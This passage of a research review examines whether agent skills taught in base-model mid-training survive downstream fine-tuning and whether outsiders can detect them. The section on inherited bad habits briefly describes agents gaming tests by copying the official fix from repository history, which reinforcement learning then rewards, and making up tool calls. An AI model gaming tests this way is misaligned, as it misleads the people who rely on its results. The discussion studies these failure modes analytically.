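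Results for the larger model after 280 billion tokens and full SFT were mixed. Its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks written from scratch, rose from 11.7 to 15.7. Its scores also rose by three points on BrowseComp and 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified, but fell by 1.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 2.1 on SWE-bench Pro. NVIDIA had used a learning rate one fifth as high for this model to protect its general abilities, and the lower rate may have limited what it learned.

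### Controls with ordinary text

Jiang and colleagues tested whether any extra training would help. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 20 billion tokens of Dolmino, a general-purpose mid-training mix, and compared it with the same base trained on their own MidTool corpus. Both models then received the same SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples.

On BFCLv3, a benchmark that tests whether models call software functions correctly, the plain base scored 39.73 after SFT, the Dolmino version 43.10 and the MidTool version 50.25. Dolmino's general text therefore produced about a third of MidTool's gain. On tasks that take several turns, it produced almost none of the gain, with scores of 15.5, 16.1 and 26.6 respectively.

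Training on MidTool's source documents, without the questions and trajectories that language models wrote from them, brought the overall score to only 42.30, so most of the benefit came from the synthetic text.

Agent data can also make a base model worse on some benchmarks. When the team combined the source documents with only its native trajectories, the BFCLv3 score rose to 47.59, but the score on τ²-Bench, which simulates customers, fell from 8.5 to 4.2, and the score on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers, fell from 13.2 to 6.8. The full corpus improved all three scores. Practice in writing correct function calls evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can complete a conversation.

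In another comparison, base models learned more from text that contained no agent runs than from agent trajectories. In *SPT*, Sun, Li and Cheng (2026) mid-trained three small bases on "skills", packages of written instructions and supporting files that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. Their controls used the same number of tokens, about 348 million, from either Dolmino or a collection of agent trajectories. The bases had finished only general pre-training, so they were less likely to have already learned the same things in an earlier mid-training stage.

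After identical function-calling SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.5 on four tool-use benchmarks with no mid-training, 33.3 with mid-training on general text, 44.1 on trajectories and 53.5 on skills. The ranking was the same for the other two bases. The trajectories may have been a weak comparison, since about 44 per cent of their tokens came from household and other simulated physical tasks. Even so, checking a base only for trajectories could miss other inherited agent training.

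### Does the lead survive reinforcement learning?

In the MidTool experiments, reinforcement learning usually increased the difference between the two models, though it might have erased it by teaching both the same skills. The table again gives the plain base's score first.

| Model and post-training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 39.7 → 50.3 | 8.5 → 12.2 | 13.2 → 18.7 |
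| 4B, SFT and reinforcement learning | 39.5 → 54.2 | 13.0 → 20.0 | 14.5 → 23.8 |
| 8B, SFT | 47.6 → 51.1 | 10.4 → 14.8 | 15.2 → 17.8 |
| 8B, SFT and reinforcement learning | 45.8 → 55.1 | 17.6 → 21.3 | 15.7 → 25.2 |

The lead grew in five of the six cases. On BFCLv3, reinforcement learning lowered the plain bases' scores slightly but raised those of the mid-trained bases.

During this training, the mid-trained models began with higher rewards and improved faster. The plain models' rewards had nearly caught up by the end, but the benchmark gap remained. Plausibly, a plain base can learn the tasks it is trained on but transfers less of that learning to unfamiliar tools. The training lasted only 64 steps, so a longer run could still close the gap.

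Some abilities didn't improve. Every version scored zero on MCP-Universe's web-search tasks, and after SFT the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks fell from 4.4 to 1.5 per cent. Scores on BFCLv3's hallucination tests, where higher is better, also fell after SFT at both model sizes. With reinforcement learning added, the mid-trained models did better than the plain ones on those tests.

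Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning on the 30-billion-parameter model with and without mid-training. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-trained version led by 2.0 points at the start (63.2 to 61.2) and 2.6 points at the end (63.0 to 60.4). The lead didn't disappear straight away, but 20 steps are too few to show much more than that.

### How much fine-tuning the head start replaces

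A downstream developer may care less about the final score than about how little agent data it takes to reach it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Kimi-Dev* for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. They mid-trained it at Moonshot on about 150 billion tokens. Just under half came from GitHub code changes, and the rest came from a smaller set of synthetic reasoning and simulated agent interactions, repeated four times. They then trained it with SFT and reinforcement learning on separate coding steps, such as finding the faulty file or writing a fix, each of which the model completes in a single response without acting as an agent.

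The team saved a checkpoint after each stage. They fine-tuned each checkpoint and the plain base on between 100 and 5,016 trajectories from SWE-smith, then tested the resulting models as agents on SWE-bench Verified. The plain base reached its best score with all 5,016 trajectories. The final checkpoint matched that score with only 100, using 48 times fewer fine-tuning tokens.

The checkpoint with only mid-training didn't do quite as well as the later checkpoints with little or no agent fine-tuning, but it matched them at 200 trajectories. This suggests that mid-training alone cut the fine-tuning needed by a factor of roughly 24. Mid-training also seems to have helped with longer tasks. After fine-tuning on all the trajectories, the plain model gained little from more than about 50 turns, while the mid-trained one kept improving until about 60.

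With so little fine-tuning needed, a developer could turn a mid-trained base into a capable agent with a dataset too small to look like a serious agent programme. But even if mid-training saves a lot of fine-tuning data, it doesn't necessarily give a big lead to developers who already have plenty, as *daVinci-Dev* shows. The paper uses the same Qwen2.5 base with two fine-tuning sets, SWE-smith and its own set of successful agent runs, which has about six times as many tokens. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

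| 72B starting point | Fine-tuned on SWE-smith | Fine-tuned on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain base | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Mid-trained on rearranged pull requests | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Kimi-Dev, after reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 56.2 |

Mid-training on the rearranged pull requests gave the model an 8.4-point lead over the plain base when both were fine-tuned on SWE-smith, and a 1.6-point lead with the better fine-tuning set. Kimi-Dev went from more than ten points ahead of the plain base to slightly behind it. Switching to the better set raised the plain base's score by 18.6 points, more than twice what mid-training added with SWE-smith. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the lead from mid-training fell from 4.7 points to 1.1.

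Mid-training and fine-tuning therefore seem to teach some of the same things, so a developer who does enough fine-tuning gets less from mid-training. NVIDIA's results support this only in part. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the SFT, the smaller model's lead on SWE-bench Multilingual shrank from 8.2 points to 3.7, and the larger model's lead on DeepSWE shrank from 6.0 to 4.0. But the smaller model's lead on SWE-bench Verified grew from 0.8 to 3.8.

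The two mid-training recipes are harder to compare. *daVinci-Dev* matches Kimi-Dev's mid-trained checkpoint with less than half as many tokens, scoring 46.4 against about 46.0, but the paper takes the Kimi-Dev score from a graph. Its comparison with better fine-tuning data uses the Kimi-Dev checkpoint from after reinforcement learning, because Moonshot hadn't released the earlier one, so that result reflects each model's whole training history and not just its mid-training.

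Real agent runs seem to matter here too. With the better fine-tuning set, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 56.5 after mid-training on Python pull requests alone, no better than the plain base. Adding the real runs to mid-training raised the score to 57.8. But the successful runs appear in both mid-training and fine-tuning, so the model may have gained partly from extra training on the same examples.

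### Size, noise and generality

Leads of one or two points deserve little weight. NVIDIA trained each model once, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of this size may come from variation between runs. The 0.8-point lead from natural software data on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance. The three-point lead from the traces is more credible, because the model with traces also beat the one without them in all five other harnesses. Sun and colleagues averaged each result over five training runs, so their ranking is less likely to be due to chance, but their models are much smaller.

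None of these experiments shows that mid-training is the best place for agent data. Singhal and colleagues didn't try using the same tokens for longer pre-training or SFT. This matters less for the question of what a base passes on, since the downstream developer inherits the skill whether or not the upstream developer taught it efficiently.

The effect extends beyond software and web research. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) tests it on formal theorem proving, where a computer checks every step of a proof. After one pass of SFT, the mid-trained models with 9 and 35 billion parameters were each about five points ahead of their plain versions, and they stayed ahead through the fifth pass. Because the leads appear in such different fields, they are unlikely to come from a quirk of one benchmark.

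But the largest model in these experiments has 120 billion parameters, far fewer than the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, a frontier open-weight model. The researchers also chose the data with benchmarks like these in mind, so the leads would probably be smaller on unrelated tasks. Outsiders could run the same experiment on K2-Horizon, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after its agentic mid-training. For most other open-weight families, the developer hasn't published a checkpoint they would need.

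### The fine-tuning is agent training too

The main limitation of these comparisons is that the post-training itself nearly always teaches agent skills. NVIDIA's SFT set consists of about 430,000 trajectories, mostly generated by Zhipu's GLM-5.2. All three AgentFounder sets contain trajectories, the MidTool models train on tool-use examples, and the Kimi-Dev and daVinci-Dev comparisons use recorded runs of coding agents. These experiments measure $\Delta(p)$ when $p$ is agent training, but a company that fine-tunes a base to summarize contracts needs to know $\Delta(p)$ for that kind of training.

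That lead could be larger, because agent fine-tuning can help the plain base catch up, while fine-tuning on contract summaries doesn't. The shrinking leads in *daVinci-Dev* are consistent with this. The lead could also be smaller, because a model may have useful skills that appear only after some agent training. Consistent with this second possibility, the mid-trained checkpoint that Yang and colleagues tested was behind the later ones with no agent fine-tuning but level with them after 200 examples.

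Sun and colleagues came closer to the company's situation when they repeated their comparison with Tulu 3, a general instruction-tuning set, in place of function-calling SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model mid-trained on trajectories still averaged 41.0 on the tool-use benchmarks, compared with 30.4 for the one mid-trained on general text and 26.5 for the one with no mid-training. At the two smaller sizes, trajectories beat general text by only about two points. The benchmarks don't cover long interactive tasks, so a good score is weak evidence that a model could finish one.

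*daVinci-Dev* also reports results for some mid-trained checkpoints without SFT. After mid-training on Python pull requests and real agent runs, the 32-billion-parameter checkpoint solved 49.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and the 72-billion-parameter one solved 54.8 per cent. The agent runs came from SWE-agent, the harness also used for the test, so the models had already been trained on its tools and format. The paper reports that the checkpoints could solve tasks without SFT only when the mid-training data included those runs.

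## Does the skill show if the downstream developer adds no agent training?

Base models with agentic mid-training use tools better than the same models without it, even when neither is fine-tuned afterwards. It is less clear what happens when a company fine-tunes one of these models on something unrelated, like contract summaries, because researchers usually follow mid-training with more agent training.

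### Bases tested as they are

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared three small Qwen3 base models with copies they had mid-trained on synthetic agent trajectories. They had a language model invent tens of thousands of tools and simulate their outputs. In one task, a customer returns two products with defective screens, and the agent has to check the return against the shop's policy, email the customer, restock the items and refund $649.48. An agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b generated about 23,000 trajectories for tasks like this, totaling 200 million tokens. The researchers trained each Qwen copy on three passes through these trajectories.

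Castellani and colleagues report no SFT between mid-training and the tests. The benchmarks mostly check whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The table gives the plain base model's score first, in per cent.

| Model | ACEBench | BFCL, non-live | BFCL, live | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 30.7 → 39.7 | 29.7 → 33.3 | 9.8 → 20.5 | 59.1 → 66.4 |
| 1.7B | 37.7 → 46.6 | 62.8 → 65.5 | 39.3 → 40.9 | 61.1 → 68.6 |
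| 4B | 58.3 → 65.1 | 69.0 → 70.1 | 43.2 → 53.8 | 76.1 → 81.3 |

All twelve scores rose, by about six points on average, after training on only about 0.6 billion tokens, counting all three passes. NVIDIA's long run used 50.3 billion trace tokens.

But the Qwen3 base models could already do much of this. The 4-billion-parameter base model beat the mid-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model on all four tests. Alibaba doesn't document whether the base models were trained on agent trajectories, so the existing skill could come from ordinary code and instruction data or from undisclosed agent data.

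The experiment also has no control model trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Each model was tested right after training on the trajectories, whereas a downstream developer would normally do further fine-tuning after that training.

Single function calls are also far easier than long tasks, for which the best evidence comes from larger models trained on much more agent data. Without any SFT, a K2-Horizon base completes over a third of Terminal-Bench tasks, and the daVinci-Dev checkpoints solve about half of SWE-bench Verified in a familiar harness. A company could connect a base model like these to tools, do no training, and truthfully make the own-training claim about a working agent.

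### How little it takes to bring the skill out

The easiest way to improve a base model's behaviour is to put worked examples in its prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't agent training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on mathematics without such examples, and the models often gave unformatted or nonsensical responses. With enough attempts, though, they produced correctly formatted answers and solved hard problems.

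A base model that fails in a bare harness may therefore have trouble only with the format, which a few examples could show it. But agent examples use a lot of context, because a single trajectory can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Fine-tuning on a few dozen trajectories can have a large effect, but the most striking example is weak evidence about base models. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 78 trajectories in which GPT-5 worked with four PhD students on software and research tasks. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent.

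GAIR, the research group that released LIMI, started from the finished GLM-4.5 rather than a base model, according to the group's model card. That model had already been through "comprehensive post-training", including reinforcement learning, according to *GLM-4.5*. LIMI's 78 training examples therefore improved an existing agent.

Part of the gain also seems to come from the harness. Xiao and colleagues collected the trajectories in the same command-line harness they used for AgencyBench. On seven other tests, the average rose from 42.1 to 45.6 with that harness, but by only about one point without it. The training tasks may also have been very similar to the benchmark's tasks. The paper gives a five-part request to build the board game Gomoku as an example of its user queries, and building a Gomoku game is one of AgencyBench's ten tasks.

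The same examples helped other models less. GAIR reports that Qwen3-32B rose from 8.4 to 20.5 per cent on AgencyBench, and Qwen3-8B from 7.3 to 10.6. How much skill the 78 examples can bring out evidently depends on the model, although GLM-4.5 is also about ten times the size of Qwen3-32B.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a similar effect from training GLM-4.6 on 239 trajectories, which raised its score on the Toolathlon benchmark by 47 per cent in relative terms. GLM-4.6 produced the trajectories itself by attempting chains of linked pull requests, then graded each result against the code the real developers had written. Only close matches went into the training set.

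No stronger model supplied the trajectories, so GLM-4.6 could presumably do such tasks already and learned to do them more reliably. It did get some outside help from the grader, which had the real code and gave feedback on failed attempts. GLM-4.6 is also a finished model rather than a base model.

Yang and colleagues report the closest figure for a mid-trained base. Their Qwen2.5 checkpoint matched its more heavily trained successors after about 200 trajectories.

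### Does post-training switch the skill on or add it?

A small fine-tune might mostly bring out skill that the model already has, or it might teach the model something new. If agent post-training mostly brings out existing skill, then the model of a company that adds no agent training still has most of that skill, and a customer could bring it out with a few examples. If agent post-training adds skill, the company's model really is less capable.

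Researchers have mostly argued about this for reasoning, using pass@k (success in at least one of $k$ attempts). For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem on the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 per cent.

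A trained model can beat its base model on one attempt but lose to it over many, because reinforcement learning makes some solutions much more likely and others less likely. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2 to 30 per cent, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

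Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid argument for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They conclude that current reinforcement learning draws on abilities the base model already has. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can add new abilities.

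Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They ran a base model alongside a "thinking" version of it, trained to reason at length before answering. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the thinking model's internal activity to classify the kind of reasoning step involved, such as checking a result. They then pushed the base model towards that kind of step by adding a vector to its internal activity. Each pair of models needed only 5 to 15 such vectors.

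| Training of the 32B thinking model | Base on MATH500 | Steered base | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| SFT on another model's reasoning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across all model sizes and three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for those trained with SFT. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's output teaches it new steps.

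They acknowledge that the low figure for SFT could also reflect a weakness in their steering method. The steered base model needs the thinking model running beside it to choose each step, so the result doesn't show that a base model can reason this well by itself.

Agentic mid-training teaches a model to imitate trajectories, often ones generated by another model, so it is more like distillation than reinforcement learning. If these findings from mathematics also hold for agent tasks, mid-training can give a base model new skills, and later reinforcement learning would mostly elicit them.

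NVIDIA's results fit this. With identical SFT, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised pass@k on all four benchmarks, for example from 72.3 to 77.0 per cent with three attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual. Singhal and colleagues take this to mean that the model can solve more tasks, not just the same ones more reliably. But they allowed only three to eight attempts, and a model that was only more reliable would also score higher with so few.

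Reinforcement learning may be able to add more skill in tool use than in mathematics. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. If it can make only one search per attempt, extra attempts don't help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures success with $k$ attempts and up to $T$ rounds of tool use in each.

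The test used 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts and five rounds. The starting model solved 77 of them at least once. Reinforcement learning on 200 training problems raised the total to 81, with five questions gained and one lost. SFT on the same problems lowered it from 77 to 73, with three gained and seven lost.

This is only weak evidence against extending Yue and colleagues' conclusion to tool use. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five. On a control set of mathematics problems, which the training didn't cover, three problems changed in each direction. The difference between the two training methods is better supported, since the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT model couldn't, and the reverse happened only once. Imitation may have done so badly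 because the SFT trajectories came from the dataset's annotations and not from a stronger agent.

Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked by favouring strategies the starting model already used, mainly improving how it combined search results. That is close to switching on an existing skill, but the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what a base checkpoint contains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) continued the wider dispute about reasoning. Its full title adds "Beyond the Base Model", which contradicts Yue and colleagues.

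Agent post-training probably both adds skill and brings out skill the model already has, but it is hard to see how the smallest fine-tunes could mainly add skill. A model can learn how to use a harness from a hundred trajectories, but it can't learn much from them about the hundreds of unrelated bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so most of what it needs to fix those bugs must already be in the weights.

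### Does later training erase it?

A company that fine-tunes a model on contract summaries, without training that preserves tool use, may unintentionally weaken the model's ability to use tools. Neural networks often lose skills when they train on something else, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

The most relevant evidence is Sun and colleagues' experiment with general instruction tuning, which suggests that much of the skill can survive, at least in the largest of their three models.

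Yang and colleagues' checkpoints provide a second test, because the SFT and reinforcement learning after mid-training used only single-response coding steps. The team ran each checkpoint in the SWE-agent harness without agent fine-tuning. Both later checkpoints beat the mid-trained one, so the single-response training had improved performance in the harness.

However, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning did worse than the one after SFT. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had fitted the model too closely to the single-response format. The damage seems to have been shallow, because the two checkpoints performed about equally well after a single update on agent trajectories. Fixing bugs is close to the agent's job, so the result may not apply to a model trained on contracts.

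Other fine-tuning has done more harm. For comparison with LIMI, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on 7,610 trajectories from web agents, and its score on the retail part of τ²-Bench fell from 36.8 to 13.2 per cent. When they fine-tuned it on 10,000 coding-agent samples instead, the score fell to 16.7 per cent. If training on one kind of agent task can lower scores on another, training on summarisation might lower them too. Part of the measured drop could come from a change of format, which a few examples might reverse.

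Training on mathematics can also make a model's tool use less reliable. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without tools, increased "tool hallucination", in which a model calls tools that don't exist or don't suit the task. Other ways of strengthening reasoning, including distillation, had a similar effect. The models still called tools but were worse at judging when a call made sense. A company that trains a model to reason about contracts could end up with the same problem.

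A model probably forgets less when the fine-tune is short and the learning rate is low, because its weights change less. Failing a test doesn't prove that the model has lost the skill. If a few examples restore it, the fine-tuning only hid it, so a developer who wants the skill gone has to remove it deliberately.

### Do bad habits pass down too?

K2-Horizon's mid-training runs provide some evidence that a base model picks up habits from its training data, such as getting stuck interrupting a terminal instead of waiting, or making up tool calls.

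Models could inherit shortcut-taking the same way. Singhal and colleagues remove runs in which the agent found the official fix in a repository's history, but they don't test whether a model trained on those runs would start looking there. They also filter only for shortcuts they know about.

An upstream developer's own post-training might correct some of these habits. An agent that gets stuck fails its task, so reinforcement learning would make getting stuck less likely. Fine-tuning on contract summaries would not directly correct these habits, because the summaries contain no tool calls. A company that skips agent training could therefore keep bad habits that the upstream developer removed from its own finished model.

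The opposite can happen with shortcuts. If the scoring rule checks only whether the tests pass, a fix copied from the repository's history gets full marks, and reinforcement learning makes copying more common. A company that starts from the base would avoid that extra reinforcement. Which effect is larger will depend on the habit and on how carefully the upstream developer scored its agents.

### An experiment that would settle it

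None of these studies fine-tunes an agentic base on a narrow, non-agentic task and then tests it on long tasks. NVIDIA already has most of what such a study would need, because it mid-trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter base with and without agent traces. It could fine-tune both copies on contract summaries instead of agent trajectories, then test them in several harnesses, including some that don't appear in the traces.

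Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the copy with traces over the copy without them. The share of the lead that survives is then

$$R = \frac{\Delta(\text{after the summaries})}{\Delta(\text{before the summaries})}$$

If the lead is 20 points before the summaries and 15 after, $R$ is 0.75, meaning three quarters of the inherited advantage has survived. Repeating this with 10 million, 100 million and one billion tokens of summaries would show how quickly the advantage fades. The tasks would need to range from two or three tool calls to several hours of work. If both copies score close to zero before the summaries, $R$ has no useful meaning.

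A low $R$ could mean that the summaries erased the skill or only hid it. To find out, NVIDIA could put a few example trajectories in the prompt, then fine-tune both copies on 100 trajectories. If the copy with traces regains its lead, the skill was still there. If the two copies improve at the same rate, the summaries probably erased it.

The same models could help settle whether post-training activates existing skill or adds new skill. NVIDIA would fine-tune a third model on agent trajectories, starting from the copy with traces, and give it and the summary-trained model several hundred attempts at each task. If the summary-trained model eventually solves nearly all the tasks the third model solves, agent post-training mostly made existing skill more reliable. Tasks that only the third model solves would be evidence of added skill.

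Testing for habits would require new mid-training runs, which could use a much smaller model. One copy would train on a set of traces in which the agent often looks up the official fix, and another on the same set without the traces where it does so. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies on summaries, leave the fix in each test repository's history, and count how often each copy looks for it.

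## Can an outsider tell whether a base model has seen agent data?

An outsider usually can't tell with any confidence whether a base model was trained on agent data. Anyone who downloads the weights can measure how well the model picks an agent's next step, how well it predicts agent text and whether it can operate a tool. But some base models do well on these tests without any documented agent data, and others have documented agent data and still score zero. Memorisation of a particular agent record is stronger evidence, but no test can show that a model was trained on no agent data.

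### Exam questions made from agent runs

Base models often fail when run in an agent harness. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by turning agent runs and other records of technical work into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on web research. Most prompts start with three solved examples that show the model the answer format.

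In one multiple-choice question, the model reads what an agent has done so far to fix a bug and chooses the agent's next step. The correct answer is the agent's actual next plan, to rerun its reproduction script and see whether the bug was gone. The wrong options are plans from later in the same run, such as checking whether the changes affect other tests.

A completion question lists the commands for setting up a research project, which so far include installing the Python packages omegaconf and PyYAML. The model has to write the next command, and the only accepted answer is "pip install requests". A model that installs a different package the project needs gets no credit.

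The scores are good predictors of how capable a finished agent will be. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at NVIDIA on ten base models and compared the results with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.942 for the software questions and 0.962 for the research questions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, it was −0.369.

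A developer choosing a base model could therefore learn a lot from APTBench, but the scores are much less helpful for telling whether the model has seen agent data.

| Base model | Agent data before post-training | Software score | Research score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Not documented | 52.56 | 53.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Not documented | 50.01 | 66.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Deliberate use documented as absent | 49.15 | 61.47 |
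| Qwen3-8B | Not documented | 41.62 | 42.35 |
| GLM-4.5 | Documented | 40.27 | 58.64 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the hardest case to explain if a high score is proof of exposure. DeepSeek reports that it deliberately added no synthetic data to this base, yet the model scored higher than GLM-4.5 on both parts of the benchmark. Someone who took a software score above 45 as a sign of agent data would probably be wrong about both models, concluding that DeepSeek-V3 had seen such data and GLM-4.5 had not.

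GLM-4.5's average includes a score of 0.00 on one subtask, which asks for the exact next command in 241 bug-fixing runs. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97 on the same questions, and even Qwen3-1.7B scored 17.84. Qin and colleagues don't explain the zero, but it looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of skill. For example, if GLM-4.5 wrapped its commands in a different tool-call format, none of them would match. Agent training could make such a mismatch more likely. Even without this subtask, GLM-4.5 would average 46.0, still behind DeepSeek-V3 at 52.1 and Kimi K2 at 55.7.

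A high score can also come from memory. The bug-fixing runs are from the public SWE-smith set, so a base model trained on that set may have seen some of the answers. Its score would then reflect agent data, but it would look the same as a high score that came from skill.

### Can score gaps reveal the training data?

Qin and colleagues think an outsider can tell whether a base model has seen agent data, at least for models of similar size. On the software questions, Qwen3-4B scored 59.2 per cent higher than SmolLM3-3B in relative terms, and GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.1 per cent higher than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each pair is similar in size and architecture, so Qin and colleagues suggest the main difference is whether the developer optimised the pre-training data for agents.

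But the models in each pair also differ in the rest of their training data. For instance, Qwen3's training data includes synthetic questions and answers, which could help with a multiple-choice test.

The subtask scores also fit poorly with the idea that agent data explains GLM-4.5-Air's overall lead. If it did, GLM-4.5-Air should also lead on the questions about agents. But Llama 4 Scout beat it on the only two of the eight software subtasks that use trajectories from real agents, by 50.62 to 39.92 on choosing the next step and 28.63 to 26.97 on writing the next command. These results don't count against GLM-4.5-Air having seen agent data, because both subtasks have very long prompts, which Llama 4 Scout may handle better.

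About two thirds of GLM-4.5-Air's lead comes from a subtask on fixing failed installations, where it scored 70.07 and Llama 4 Scout scored 31.97. Those questions come from GitHub discussions and are unreliable. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions and found that 43.2 per cent didn't have exactly one correct answer that matched the answer key. Among the installation questions, 90.5 per cent had this problem. In one question from another subtask, two options had the same wording, "I need to run the script again", but only one counted as correct.

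Flawed questions can still rank models fairly well, perhaps because stronger models are better at guessing which answer the question writer had in mind. That makes the high correlations less surprising, but it also makes a gap between two models harder to interpret.

A high score could also reflect general ability rather than agent data. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks from small sets of ordinary test questions on skills such as coding, reasoning and following instructions. The average error was under 4 per cent, and the method picked the better of two models about 85 per cent of the time. These small sets probably predicted agent scores much better than whole general benchmarks do because they contained the questions that had best tracked agent scores in other models.

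If ordinary questions can predict agent performance this well, a base model can look promising without having seen agent data. It is also hard to tell whether general data or agent data explains the promise, because the developers with the best general data may also be the most likely to add agent data.

### How well does the model predict agent text?

Another approach is to show a base model a real agent run and measure how much probability it gives to what the agent did. Models divide text into tokens differently, so researchers usually compare them per byte of text:

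$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j} \log_2 P(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

The sum covers the tokens being scored, $B$ is their length in bytes, and BPB stands for bits-per-byte. Lower is better. On one set of trajectories, the base of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 0.149 and the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base scored 0.092. For a 200-byte action, that is a difference of 11.4 bits, so the Qwen model would assign the action about 2,700 times the probability.

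Yu and colleagues improved on the basic measure by scoring only the most important step. They replayed successful runs by models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and found the first step at which the project's tests passed. Across ten base models, the ranking by bits-per-byte on that step closely matched the finished models' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.915 when every step was scored.

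Yet Singhal and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, found that base-model metrics didn't track post-training results closely enough to help them choose between mid-training recipes. They tried this version of bits-per-byte, along with tests of code completion and of keeping track of a file's contents. All of these metrics did improve with mid-training.

The two findings are compatible. The finished models in the first comparison scored between 38.8 and 80.6 per cent, and even a rough measure can rank models that far apart. The second group compared versions of the same model, which often differed by only a few points after fine-tuning.

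Bits-per-byte has a different problem as a test for agent data, since better general training could lower it just as much. NVIDIA's smaller model improved from 0.171 to 0.144 after 100 billion tokens of mid-training, so exposure to agent data probably does lower the number. But 90 per cent of those tokens weren't agent traces, and Singhal and colleagues don't give the figure for a model trained without traces. An outsider also sees only the final 0.144, and can't measure the improvement without a checkpoint from before mid-training.

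The file-tracking test measures whether a model can produce the final version of a file from its full edit history. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training without records of code changes, NVIDIA's model reproduced 1.3 per cent of files exactly, compared with 29.8 per cent when such records made up half of the mix. The records came from ordinary software projects, so a model can acquire this agent-like skill from people's work alone.

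An outsider could partly separate programming skill from exposure to agent data by comparing two versions of the same material. They could have someone rewrite an agent's run as an ordinary bug report with the same code and fix, then measure a model's bits-per-byte on the code in both. A model that is simply good at programming should do well on both versions. One that does unusually well on the agent version, relative to other models, has probably seen text in that form. The test would not show whether that text was a trajectory or something similar, such as the rearranged pull requests in *daVinci-Dev*.

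The tokens around a tool call might be even more revealing. Yu and colleagues leave them out of their score for predicting agent skill, because a base model that has seen few examples of the format in its prompt can do badly on them for reasons unrelated to its coding ability. This improved the ranking on all three sets of trajectories. Someone looking for agent data would want to keep these tokens and examine the first call in a run, before the model has picked up the format from its prompt.

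### Does the model know how to use a tool?

A more direct test is to give the base model tools and a task, with no examples. Yu and colleagues did this with six base models on SWE-bench Verified. Five solved none of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2 per cent. The researchers think this model was familiar with the format of agent interactions rather than better at coding, since its finished version ranks fourth of the six.

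This result is some evidence that Alibaba trained the Qwen3.5 base on trajectories or similar text. It is better evidence than the blank space in the K2 Team's benchmark table. But it doesn't show whether the model learned from full agent runs, single tool calls or some other kind of instruction data.

The zeros are harder to interpret because they include both DeepSeek-V4 bases, although DeepSeek documents agentic data in V4's mid-training. There may have been too little of it to teach the models to operate a harness, or it may not have contained full trajectories. It may also have used a different tool format from the test's, whereas the *daVinci-Dev* checkpoints that did well without fine-tuning had already learned the test's harness.

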